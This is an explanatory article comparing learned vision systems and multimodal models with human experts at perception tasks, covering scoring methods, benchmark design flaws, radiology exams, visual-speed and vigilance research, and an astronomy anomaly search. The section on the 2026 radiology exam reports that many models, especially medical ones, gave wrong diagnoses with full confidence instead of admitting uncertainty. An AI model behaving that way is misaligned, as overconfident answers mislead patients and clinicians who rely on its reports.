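# Machines and human experts at perception tasks: speed, memory, and the judgement of what matters

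## What does it mean to compare a machine with a human expert at perception?

A perception task involves saying what is present in an image, a sound or some other signal. Examples include a radiologist looking for a tumour on a breast X-ray, a border officer comparing a traveller's face with a passport photograph, and an astronomer sorting galaxies by shape. For most of the last century such jobs needed a trained person. Computer programs now do them too, and many studies compare the programs with trained people.

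Researchers can compare a program with a human expert by showing both the same images and counting their mistakes. The count depends on choices made beforehand, above all who decides the right answers and how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more real case. Two research teams that choose differently can test the same program and reach opposite conclusions.

### How a program learns to read an image

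Nearly all the programs in these comparisons learn from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. To build a program that detects a certain disease on a scan, engineers collect many thousands of scans and label each one 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. The computer stores each scan as a grid of numbers that record the brightness at each point. The program puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a score between 0 and 1. The multipliers, called weights, start at random values, so the first scores are meaningless.

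Training adjusts the program's weights using small batches of scans. After each batch, the computer calculates a penalty from the gap between score and label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct answer. A diseased scan with a score of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, while a score of 0.2 adds 1.61, so a confident mistake is penalized far more than slight hesitation. The computer uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would shrink the penalty, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and takes the next batch. It works through the whole collection many times. Finally, the engineers test the program on scans that they held back, because a program can do very well on its training examples by fitting chance details in them.

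People can learn from labelled examples too. *Human vs. supervised machine learning* (Kühl, Goutier and colleagues, 2020) compared how 44 people and three learning algorithms found patterns in a limited set of labelled data and then used them to label cases. But a trainee radiologist gets much more than the pixels and labels given to the program in the example above. Her teacher explains why one shadow matters and another does not, and she knows what a tumour does to a patient.

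That program is a single-purpose classifier that answers one question with a score. A multimodal model is a general-purpose learned system that takes images as well as text and answers in words. Its makers train it on enormous collections of writing and pictures, largely by having it predict the next piece of text, without fixing a particular question in advance. A user can upload a scan and ask whether anything looks abnormal, then upload a photograph of a pot and ask how old it is. This breadth makes the model useful but also harder to compare with an expert, since an answer in words often comes without a score. The examiner then has to ask the model to rate its own confidence or make do with a plain yes or no.

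### Scoring a reader

In this literature, a reader is any person or system that interprets an image. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a reader detects, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader correctly clears. If a screening programme scans 10,000 people, of whom 80 have the disease, a reader with 75% sensitivity and 98% specificity finds 60 of the cases and misses 20. It also raises false alarms on about 198 of the 9,920 people without the disease.

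If the reader is a classifier, its users can change these figures without any new training. They set a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. A lower threshold finds more real cases and raises more false alarms:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 98% | 95% |
| Cases found, of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 12 |
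| False alarms, among 9,920 healthy people | 198 | 496 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 23% | 12% |

Because the disease is rare, most of the people flagged at either setting are healthy. Rarity also makes accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, a poor measure. A reader who cleared everyone without looking would miss every person with the disease, yet would be right 99.2% of the time, a higher accuracy than in either column of the table.

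Lowering the threshold adds eight detected cases and 298 false alarms, or about 37 false alarms for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a missed case harms the patient and how much a needless follow-up harms a healthy person, which better perception cannot settle. Human readers shift their thresholds too, just as a sentry reacts to fainter noises in wartime than in peacetime, though his hearing has not improved.

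Radar engineers in the Second World War devised the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to separate the quality of a detector from the setting of its threshold. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, and each threshold gives one point. The higher threshold above gives a false-alarm rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 75%, and the lower one gives 5% and 85%. Lowering the threshold through all its values traces a curve from the bottom left corner, where the system flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. Random guessing gives the straight diagonal between those corners, and a better detector has a curve that bends closer to the top left. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan gets a higher score than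 a randomly chosen healthy one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. This measure is convenient, but it gives weight to thresholds that no clinic would use.

A radiologist who answers only yes or no supplies one point, so the useful comparison is between that point and the machine's curve. Suppose she has 75% sensitivity and 98% specificity. She is then level with the program in the table, but a headline writer could truthfully claim that the program, at its lower threshold, finds more disease than she does. Suppose instead that she finds 76% of cases and raises false alarms on 4% of healthy people. The program is then the better detector, because its users could apply the lower threshold to a random two-thirds of scans and the higher one to the rest, and get the same 4% of false alarms with nearly 82% sensitivity.

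All of this assumes that somebody knows which 80 people are ill. The correct answers can come from expert labels, which record what experts said about the image, or from outcome labels, which record what later happened, such as a biopsy result or a patient's reported pain. Suppose a panel of three radiologists studies the 10,000 scans and sees the disease in only 70 of the 80 people. If the panel's opinion is the standard, the other ten count as healthy, and a program that correctly flags six of them will be scored as having raised six false alarms. Measured against expert labels, a machine may beat an individual doctor, but it can never beat the panel. With outcome labels, it can. But outcome labels are slow to arrive and have gaps, since doctors mostly biopsy people whom some reader has flagged, and an illness that every reader missed may stay out of the record for years.

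### Who was supposed to be better at what

Long before programs could learn from scans, engineers wanted a general rule for dividing work between people and machines. The best-known attempt appears in Fitts (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited this report for the American board that was planning the country's future air traffic control, and nine other psychologists wrote it with him. One page of it sets out the abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day, and those in which the machines surpassed people:

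| Humans better | Machines better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force with smoothness and precision |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information for a short time, then wiping it entirely |
| Keeping masses of information for years and recalling the relevant facts when they are needed | Reasoning deductively, which includes computing |
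| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The group gave reasons for the human strengths listed in the left-hand column. They wrote that the eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. A man can also recognise his own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, though the energy that reaches his eye is different each time, and engineers had built nothing as versatile at recognising patterns. The group also described human weaknesses. People are slow to respond, and pilots in one experiment took about a second and a half to begin correcting a disoriented aircraft. People also have difficulty attending to more than one hard problem at a time.

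The group treated judgement largely as a product of memory, which bears directly on the present debate. An experienced controller who faces an emergency unlike any he has met draws on similar cases, some of which he has only heard about. Machines of 1951 had memories, but they were poor at the selective, long-term kind that this requires. The group warned that nobody could foresee what later machines might do. They also thought people were so bad at passive watching that, as a rule, machines should monitor people and not the reverse.

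Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed that people and computers work in partnership rather than have jobs sorted between them. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who worked on computing, had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. So he wanted computers to calculate, plot and search, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses, chose the criteria, evaluated the results and stepped in when something very improbable happened. Computers might also do some diagnosis, pattern-matching and recognising of relevance, but in those areas he gave them "a clearly secondary status". He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain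 in most of its functions, and guessed that the partnership could last anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

Critics have since attacked the practice of dividing work by lists of abilities, and by 1962 Fitts himself was calling his effort "trivial and somewhat misleading", according to de Winter and Dodou (2011) in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They also quote his argument from that year that if we understood how a man performs a function, we would have a mathematical model of it and could presumably build a machine to do it, and that where we cannot build the machine, we are ignorant of the psychology. Learned systems have weakened that link between understanding and building, because engineers can train a program to recognise faces without first describing how people do it. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou already listed face recognition and lip-reading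 among the activities in which computers surpassed people under certain circumstances.

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students, through an electronic voting system, and 2,948 people in 103 countries, through a crowdsourcing site, whether humans or machines were better at the ability described in each of the list's eleven statements. Respondents gave machines the advantage in detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts and his colleagues had credited to people, but still gave humans the advantage in judgement. The results show what people believed in 2015, and few respondents can have tested a machine against a human expert. De Winter and Hancock add that Fitts and his colleagues had anticipated some of the apparent disagreements in 1951, granting, for instance, that instruments can respond to wavelengths outside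 the range of human eyes and ears.

### Three claims

Three claims that people still make about learned systems and experts follow the survey's pattern, in which machines take over seeing and remembering while people keep judgement.

One view is that machines' advantage over human experts comes mainly from speed and memory. On this view, a program can look at more images than any person could, without tiring, and draw on more past cases, but it need not read a single image better than a good expert would with enough time and complete records.

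Another claim is that learned systems lack the judgement to decide which features of a situation matter, for what purpose and how much. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about memory. If Fitts and his colleagues were right that judgement grows largely out of long memory and apt recall, then a machine with a vast store of cases should have acquired some judgement, unless it cannot recall the right cases when they are relevant.

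The last claim is that some cases where the model and the expert disagree reveal patterns in the images that experts had overlooked. Expert labels cannot test this, because scoring against them counts the expert as right in every disagreement. The evidence has to come from outcomes.

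## Where do machines now match people at perception, and are the tests fair?

By late 2026, learned systems matched people on some perception tasks but trailed badly on others that most adults find easy. One network is as good as people at spotting which of three pictures shows a different solid object. The best multimodal models still fail almost three-quarters of the counting questions in a recent test. On difficult X-rays and scans, the best of them come close to specialists by one measure and fall well short by another. These results depend on who took the test, how they saw the pictures and which questions the testers kept.

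### Giving both sides the same task

Linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge a person has, from performance, what the person does with it on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who loses her way in a long sentence still knows the grammar of her language. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, applied this distinction to vision in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine may fail where people succeed because of the conditions under which it had to answer, even though it has the underlying ability. Test conditions can also explain people's failures. The human eye sees fine detail only in a small central area, so a person who glances at a picture takes in much less than a program that receives every pixel.

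To make comparisons fairer, Firestone suggested putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each side a version of the task that suits it. One of his cases concerns adversarial images, pictures altered or built so that a classifier confidently gives an absurd label, such as "armadillo" for a patch of static. These errors are weaker evidence that machines see differently from people than they seem, because the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "static, with a hint of armadillo". Firestone and his colleague Zhenglong Zhou put people in the same position by showing them the images and asking which label the machine had picked. People guessed it more often than chance. Researchers led by Gamaleldin Elsayed put a human limit on the machine instead, giving their networks a first stage that blurred the outer parts of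 a picture roughly as the eye does. They then made altered images that fooled those networks and flashed them at people for less than a tenth of a second. At that speed, people also leaned towards the wrong label.

Someone determined to defend a machine can abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on the conditions, so that no result ever counts against it. How much to allow for the conditions depends on the purpose of the comparison. A psychologist who wants to know whether a network represents shape should remove every accidental obstacle. But a patient who uploads an MRI scan to a chatbot is affected by any errors those obstacles cause.

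*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives experimenters a checklist for fair comparisons, which includes showing people and machines the same images under equivalent viewing conditions and giving them equivalent instructions. The paper also shows how a small mismatch in testing can create an apparent difference between them. Earlier researchers had found that people can recognise an object in a tiny crop of a photograph but not in a slightly smaller one, while classifiers showed no such sudden drop on the same crops. But those crops had been chosen as the smallest that people could recognise. When Funke and colleagues instead searched for the smallest crops a neural network could recognise, its score also fell sharply once those crops were shrunk further.

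Another check by Funke and colleagues shows that a good score is not enough to infer how a network solves a task. They trained a network to say whether a tangle of line segments contained a closed outline, and it did well. People solve this by following the outline round, but the network may not have. A second network that could use only small patches of the picture, never the whole outline, did nearly as well because the task contained clues that no one had intended.

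Models can sometimes answer questions on image-based tests without seeing the images. OpenAI's o3, one of several models tested on a Japanese radiology board exam, got 67% of the questions right from the text alone and 72% with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. The images added only five percentage points, so the 72% score is a poor measure of how well the model reads scans. In the medical benchmark *ClinEdge* (2026), an expert also checks how the model interpreted the scan, and a correct answer based on a misreading counts as a failure.

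### Which people, and how many of them are ill

Whether a machine is "better than a human" depends on which human it is compared with. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gave 50 hard cases to four qualified radiologists, who averaged 83%, and four trainees, who averaged 45%. A program that scored 60% on those cases would beat the average trainee but fall well short of the average radiologist. An average also doesn't show how well the best individual did. For a hospital, the sensible baseline is whoever would otherwise read the scan, which may be a tired trainee at night or, in some screening programmes, two specialists in turn.

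The mix of cases matters just as much. A test needs many sick patients to measure sensitivity, but that also raises the share of alarms that are right. In a screening programme, only 23% of alarms were right for the earlier reader with 75% sensitivity and 98% specificity. On a laboratory set of 200 scans, half of them diseased, she would find 75 cases and raise two false alarms. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 97% of her alarms would now be right.

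The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's description of its own radiology model, uses reconstructions of the exam that certifies British radiologists. The older format had 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, to report in 35 minutes. The reconstruction of the current format has 25 cases, all abnormal. A reader who called every case abnormal would lose no marks for it on the current version, but would be useless in a clinic.

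Human readers also judge cases differently depending on how common the disease is, whereas a program with a fixed threshold does not. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. A laboratory comparison can therefore overstate how well both doctors and machines perform, which is one reason researchers now run trials inside working screening programmes.

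### Questions that anyone can answer

Unlike the medical exams, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) consists of questions that ordinary adults can answer by looking at a picture. The team, based at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, collected 2,876 of them, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, which way a little fox is looking, and what the letters in a bubble spell.

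Each question in the set had to have one answer that the image alone supports. Three adults who had not written the question answered it independently, with 60 seconds each, and normally all three had to be right. If they disagreed, the team rewrote the question, discarded it or, where one person had made a careless mistake, had someone check it again. The team also discarded questions answerable from the text alone, a weakness of the Japanese exam. Eight multimodal models then answered each remaining question three times, and another model judged whether their answers matched the correct one.

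OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. The weakest of the eight models solved 24.0%. Astra did best at telling apart things that look alike (83.4%) and at reading shapes and charts (82.5%). It solved only 27.5% of the 131 counting questions, but no other model did better.

Two of the rules Su and colleagues used to choose questions distort these scores in opposite directions. They kept questions that people answered correctly, which raises the human score, then removed those that models found easy, to keep the test challenging, which lowers the model score. Suppose people and a model each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes. The testers keep the 900 that people solved, and the model solves about 810 of those. If the testers then drop 700 of the 810 as too easy for machines, 200 questions remain. People score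 100% on these and the model scores 55%, although the two began as equals. Su and colleagues do not say which models they used for this screening or how many questions they dropped, so nobody can correct the scores for it.

The scoring rule raises the results, because a question counts as solved if any one of the three tries is right. A model gains from this only if its answers vary. With an independent 30% chance of success on each try, it would solve 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the questions. GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% therefore fits a single-try accuracy anywhere from 22%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 65.6%, if it got them right every time. The human reviewers faced the opposite rule, since one wrong answer among three people normally sent a question back.

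The reviewers could also zoom in on the original image, while some models, including Qwen-3.8-Max, received a resized copy. The team reports no average human score, and human accuracy is near 100% only because questions that people found hard were removed. Su and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the results diagnostic of the retained questions and warn against reading them as everyday error rates.

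The weakness at counting is probably real despite these objections. In an earlier round of the same test, all eight models failed 61.8% of the counting questions on all three tries. But the counting questions may not all be "easy for people". One asks how many rings in a picture match the colour of a marked ring, and the answer is 106. Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. To answer correctly within the 60-second limit, a person would have to find and count almost two matching rings a second, and the team's own protocol is to remove questions that need extensive counting.

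Other failures are harder to excuse. A speech bubble in one picture contains the nonsense word "cirto", and four leading models all read it as "grito", the Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. They gave the word one would expect in a bubble of that shape instead of the letters on the page. In another picture, zigzag stripes form a panda, and the same four models misidentified it as a cat, a tiger or a fox.

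### Seeing the whole picture

Psychologists have been interested in problems like the hidden panda for a century. The Gestalt school in Germany studied how people group scattered marks into a whole, as when a ring of dots looks like a circle. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 2,813 pictures in 12 families. Some redraw an animal photograph in typed characters, so that only the density of the symbols shows the outline. Others arrange the objects in a street or garden scene so that they spell a word when seen from a distance. The 11 models tested recognised 78% of ordinary animal photographs but averaged only 19% across the 12 families, and the best model reached 30%.

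Seven people who had not worked on the study averaged 66% on a sample of 120 pictures. In the main run, the models had to describe each picture in detail and got a hint about the kind of answer expected, whereas people got plain questions. To make the instructions equal, the team gave three models the same 60-question form that some of the people had filled in, with the same wording and scoring. The models scored 28%, 30% and 18%, close to their earlier results, while the people averaged 66.67%. That human average comes from only two participants, but it agrees with the average for all seven.

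The human score also depends on how successes are counted. Of the 120 pictures, 80 were solved by most of the people who saw them, and 107 by at least one person. If people were credited as generously as HumanSightBench credits models, with one success in the group counting as a solution, the human score would be 89%.

The gap between people and models varies enormously from one family to the next:

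| What the viewer had to recognise | People | Best of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Text in mirror image | 37.1% | 78.5% |
| Animal in black-and-white patches | 71.4% | 88.2% |
| Chinese phrase with strokes covered | 62.9% | 78.1% |
| Phrase split between lettering and its shadow | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Animal drawn in typed characters | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Well-known person in an abstract portrait | 57.1% | 7.9% |
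| Word hidden in a scene | 82.9% | 8.4% |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 80.0% | 5.0% |

The paper focuses on the black-and-white patches as the case where a machine beat people, but in its figures the best model is ahead in four families. The lead in the shadow family is too small to be meaningful, because each human percentage is based on 35 answers and one more correct answer would raise it by almost three points. The right-hand column also favours machines, because it shows the score of whichever model did best in each row, and its top four results came from three models made by three different companies.

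Some scores in the table reflect knowledge of a script as well as perception. Several test families use Chinese text, and two of OpenAI's models transcribed all 107 mirrored English sentences but failed on every mirrored Chinese phrase. Flipping an image is the same operation in both scripts, so the difference must come from how well those models know each script. Results were similarly split on text with covered strokes, where three of the GPT models scored 1% or less and Google's and Alibaba's latest models scored over 70%.

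The hidden words and animals require only trivial knowledge, yet no model came near people at finding them. A model would describe a springtime scene accurately, down to the white ornaments on a pink bench, and miss that the ornaments spelled "Faith". The testers limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which are short pieces of text, and provided no tools for shrinking or blurring the picture, which is roughly what a person does by squinting. In Firestone's terms, the result shows poor performance under those conditions, and a model with such tools might do better. Pu and colleagues also did not test any version of GPT-6. In HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6%, compared with 37.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores in the table may already be out of date, though Astra was one of the models that missed the panda.

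### Solid shapes and surfaces

People see the world through two eyes and a moving head, but most vision programs have learned from unrelated single photographs. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested whether a network trained more as people are would judge shape as well as they do. Their best candidate, VGGT, learned from sets of photographs taken at different places in the same scene. It was trained to work out where each camera had stood and how far away everything was, and it had no built-in notion of an object.

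Each question in the test shows three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of another object, and the viewer has to find the odd one out. Some of the objects are chairs and cars, and others are invented shapes. More than 300 people supplied 25,000 answers. VGGT cannot answer questions, so the researchers inferred its choices from its confidence. When it estimates depth from a pair of pictures, it also estimates how sure it is at each point. Two views of one object fit together, so they give higher confidence than views of two different objects. The researchers ran all three pairings and took the picture whose pairings gave the lowest confidence as the odd one out.

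VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9% on a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100%. On a trial with three choices, those scores would correspond to about 89% and 86% correct. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the result is a tie. A well-regarded network trained on single images, which also serves as VGGT's first stage, scored only 28.5% on the same scale.

The comparison avoids some common problems. VGGT had no training on the task and no written instructions to misunderstand, and the test relies on shapes, so background knowledge is of little use. However, the team tried four networks of this type on the benchmark and only VGGT reached the human level, so the result does not show that networks trained this way match people in general. People also took longest, by up to about a second, on the trials that VGGT resolved only in its later layers of processing.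 Bonnen and colleagues do not infer from this that both go through the same steps, because people move their eyes around the pictures and VGGT processes everything at once. The same trials may simply be hard for both.

Results are more mixed for judging what things are made of. Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *APPCON-BENCH*, showed 420 people and 12 openly downloadable models computer-generated objects with glossy, dull or metallic surfaces. In the simplest task, the viewer sees a reference object and picks which of two others has the same material. Either the lighting or the shape differs from the reference, so the same material can look quite different. People were right 80.2% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3.8, was right 77.0% of the time.

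This near-tie combined two opposite results. Qwen3.8 scored slightly higher than people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%), but lower when the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%). The format of the question also made a difference. When asked whether two pictures showed the same material, with no reference to compare, people were right 63.3% of the time and Google's Gemma 4 71.2%. Judging by that question alone, machines would seem better than people at recognising materials.

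### Radiology's Last Exam

Datta and colleagues, at Ashoka University in India, designed a test to separate novices from experts. They collected scans from radiologists at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists picked 50: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 plain X-rays. Readers had to name the single most specific diagnosis for each image. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

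In August 2025 researchers ran five leading models three times each through the ordinary web interfaces that patients and doctors use. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok 4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%, while specialists scored 83%. In the same month Morton, in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*, reported on a study in which the best model matched expert radiologists on quiz cases from the Radiological Society of North America. The most likely reason for the different results is the choice of cases.

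Datta and colleagues call their set of cases "spectrum-biased", meaning that they deliberately chose unusually difficult ones. They also kept only cases with one unambiguous diagnosis that a radiologist can reach from the image alone, which guaranteed that experts could reach the answer but not that machines could. Because the task was always to name a disease, the exam also cannot show how often a model would find disease in a healthy person.

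Three months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% on the same private cases through the web interface. Through the API, set to reason at length, it averaged 57% over three runs. In a case of appendicitis, GPT-5 had switched between several bowel diseases before giving a wrong diagnosis, whereas Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described its swollen wall and ruled out the conditions that resemble appendicitis.

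The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro passed the trainees is uncertain because the original paper's scores for the trainees are inconsistent. It gives them 45% overall, but 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and no average of those three scores can be as low as 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, the average is 56%. If 56% is the true figure, Gemini 3.0 Pro roughly matched the trainees on its better setting and was behind them on the other. It was clearly behind the specialists in either case.

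The 2026 edition has 200 cases and a new scoring system based on confidence as well as correctness, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each reader rates its confidence in a diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident answer earns full marks if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong. The radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

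Unlike accuracy, these marks reward readers for admitting that they do not know. Suppose two readers each diagnose 140 of the 200 cases correctly, with full confidence. One guesses at the other 60 just as confidently and gets them wrong, so she ends with 1,400 − 600 = 800 points. The other admits that she does not know and keeps all 1,400. Many of the models behaved like the first reader. Several would have scored much better, according to the research team, if they had declined to answer more often. The models trained specially for medicine were among the worst, answering almost everything and often giving wrong answers with confidence.

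Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, came close to the radiologists on raw accuracy. A few months earlier, the same model had scored between 51% and 57% against their 83%, so a better model cannot explain the narrower gap. Both the cases and the rules had changed. Radiologists who answer "I don't know" give up the chance of a lucky guess, which would lower their accuracy while raising their points. Whatever the cause, a curve of machine progress drawn from the two editions would partly reflect changes to the exam.

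Choosing a scoring rule involves a value judgement about how much errors matter. If a confident error loses as many points as a confident correct answer gains, readers maximise their expected score by answering whenever their chance of being right is above one half. A hospital that weighed errors differently would set other penalties, which could change the ranking even if every reader interpreted the scans as before.

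The 16 models date from the middle of 2026 or earlier, and the laboratory plans to add new ones as they appear. The best score has probably risen since, because GPT-6 Astra made a large improvement on everyday pictures, but the latest published comparison with radiologists on this exam is still 758 against 988.7.

### Why a single score misleads

Fitts and his colleagues gave "perceiving patterns" one line in their 1951 list and credited it to people. Based on the evidence in 2026, that line would have to be split into many, some credited to people and some to machines. Models are better than people at reading mirrored English, and some networks come close to people at judging shape in depth. Models are much worse at counting, finding a word in the layout of a scene, and detecting when they have failed to interpret a scan.

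An overall score combines these abilities in proportions that somebody set, often unintentionally. Almost half of HumanSightBench's questions are about reading text, and under 5% are about counting. If GPT-6 Astra learned to count perfectly and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise from 65.6% to about 69%. It narrowly beat Qwen-3.8-Max overall, but Qwen was better at reading text, with 62.7% against 58.0%, so somebody who used the overall score to pick a model for transcribing labels would choose wrongly. The 2026 radiology exam had a different winner for each of its three measures: Claude Fable 5 for confidence-weighted points, Gemini 3 Pro for accuracy and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 for handing doubtful cases to a human.

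A model's strength in one ability is also a poor predictor of its strength in another. Pu and colleagues ranked their 11 models separately in each of the 12 families and compared every pair of rankings. The average correlation was 0.16, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The model with the best overall average, GLM-5V-Turbo, recognised none of the 321 animals drawn in typed characters. GPT-4o, one of the oldest models in the test, recognised 152 of them. Its successor GPT-5.5, which did slightly better on ordinary photographs, recognised three.

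## What does the machine gain from speed?

Scores on these tests depend little or not at all on time, yet speed is the advantage people most readily grant to machines. Speed can mean answering quickly about one picture, getting through many pictures in a day, or working as well in the eighth hour as in the first. People are very fast with one picture but unreliable over a long shift, and no person can get through nearly as many pictures as a machine.

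### A single glance

In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996), Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot flashed photographs at 15 volunteers for 20 milliseconds each. Half of the photographs contained an animal, which could be of any kind, and all were new to the volunteers. The volunteers held down a button and let go if they saw an animal. They were right 94% of the time, and the median time to let go was 445 milliseconds. Electrodes on the scalp showed that the brain's response to pictures with an animal began to differ from its response to the others about 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

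People recognise an animal in an unfamiliar scene at close to the limit of human speed. According to *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, a review of a century of laboratory measurements, people take about 220 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and the figure has hardly changed since the 1930s. Recognising the animal takes only about a fifth of a second longer.

Experts develop a similar ability for the images they work with. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes. The radiologists still detected 70% of the abnormal ones, compared with 97% when they had unlimited time. Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran similar tests with mammograms in *The Gist of the Abnormal* (2013) and a 2016 follow-up. After half a second, radiologists could tell abnormal from normal well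 enough to pick the abnormal one of a pair about three times in four, but they did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was. They also detected abnormality better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, so they were probably responding to something spread through the tissue and not to the tumour.

A radiologist forms a useful first impression within half a second. She spends the rest of her time finding the abnormality, comparing it with earlier scans and writing the report, and the extra looking accounts for the improvement from 70% to 97%. A program that produces a score in a few milliseconds saves her only the half-second, unless somebody is willing to act on the score without those further steps.

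### A long shift

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed echoes late in their watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a similarly monotonous test. A pointer moved round a blank clock face one step a second, and about a dozen times each half-hour it jumped two steps at once. The observer sat alone for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. Observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The decline largely disappeared when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

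Even a fresh observer misses more targets when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools among overlapping, half-transparent objects, a task much like searching a bag on an X-ray screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Further experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that most of this increase came from a shift in the threshold, in which people who seldom find anything become readier to answer "nothing there" and stop looking sooner. The radiologists who missed more cancers in their ordinary workload than in a session full of them showed the same pattern.

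A program with fixed weights gives the same image the same score at any hour, however many empty images it has just processed. Fitts and his colleagues had this consistency in mind when they advised that machines should monitor people. The program's mistakes are consistent too. If it misses a certain kind of tumour, it will probably miss the next one of that kind, whereas a tired radiologist's lapse is partly chance, and a colleague looking at the same scan may well catch it.

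### A hundred million pictures

The Hubble Space Telescope has taken pictures since 1990, and no astronomer has looked closely at most of what lies in their backgrounds. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) searched the archive for unusual objects with their program AnomalyMatch. Each cutout is a small square picture centred on one source of light.

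The two researchers, both at the European Space Agency, began with only three labelled examples of their target, a rare kind of dusty disk seen edge-on around a young star. That is normally too few to train on, and AnomalyMatch makes up for this in two ways. First, it learns from unlabelled pictures. When it predicts a label with high confidence for a slightly altered copy of a picture, it is trained to predict the same label for a heavily distorted copy. Second, it ranks the pictures by score and shows the top ones to a person, who labels them and starts another round of training. After several rounds the training set held 1,400 labelled pictures, 375 of them unusual.

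The final program scored all 99.6 million cutouts in two and a half days, or about 460 a second, and loading the files took most of that time. O'Ryan and Gómez then took the 5,000 highest-scoring pictures and removed duplicates, which left 1,339 objects. O'Ryan classified these by eye and by searching the literature, and judged 163 (12%) to be ordinary. The paper doesn't state how long this took, but at a minute per object it would have been about 22 hours.

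The two report that 810 of the 1,339 objects appear in no earlier publication. Their class-by-class counts give about 750, excluding ordinary objects. These include 417 merging or interacting galaxies and 86 candidate gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of a nearer galaxy bends the light of one behind it into an arc. Confirming the lenses would take modelling or further observations. The search was meant to find edge-on disks, but the program found no new ones.

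Nobody knows how many unusual objects scored too low to reach the top 5,000. Seven in eight of the objects that O'Ryan inspected were unusual, so he could probably have found more by reading further down the list.

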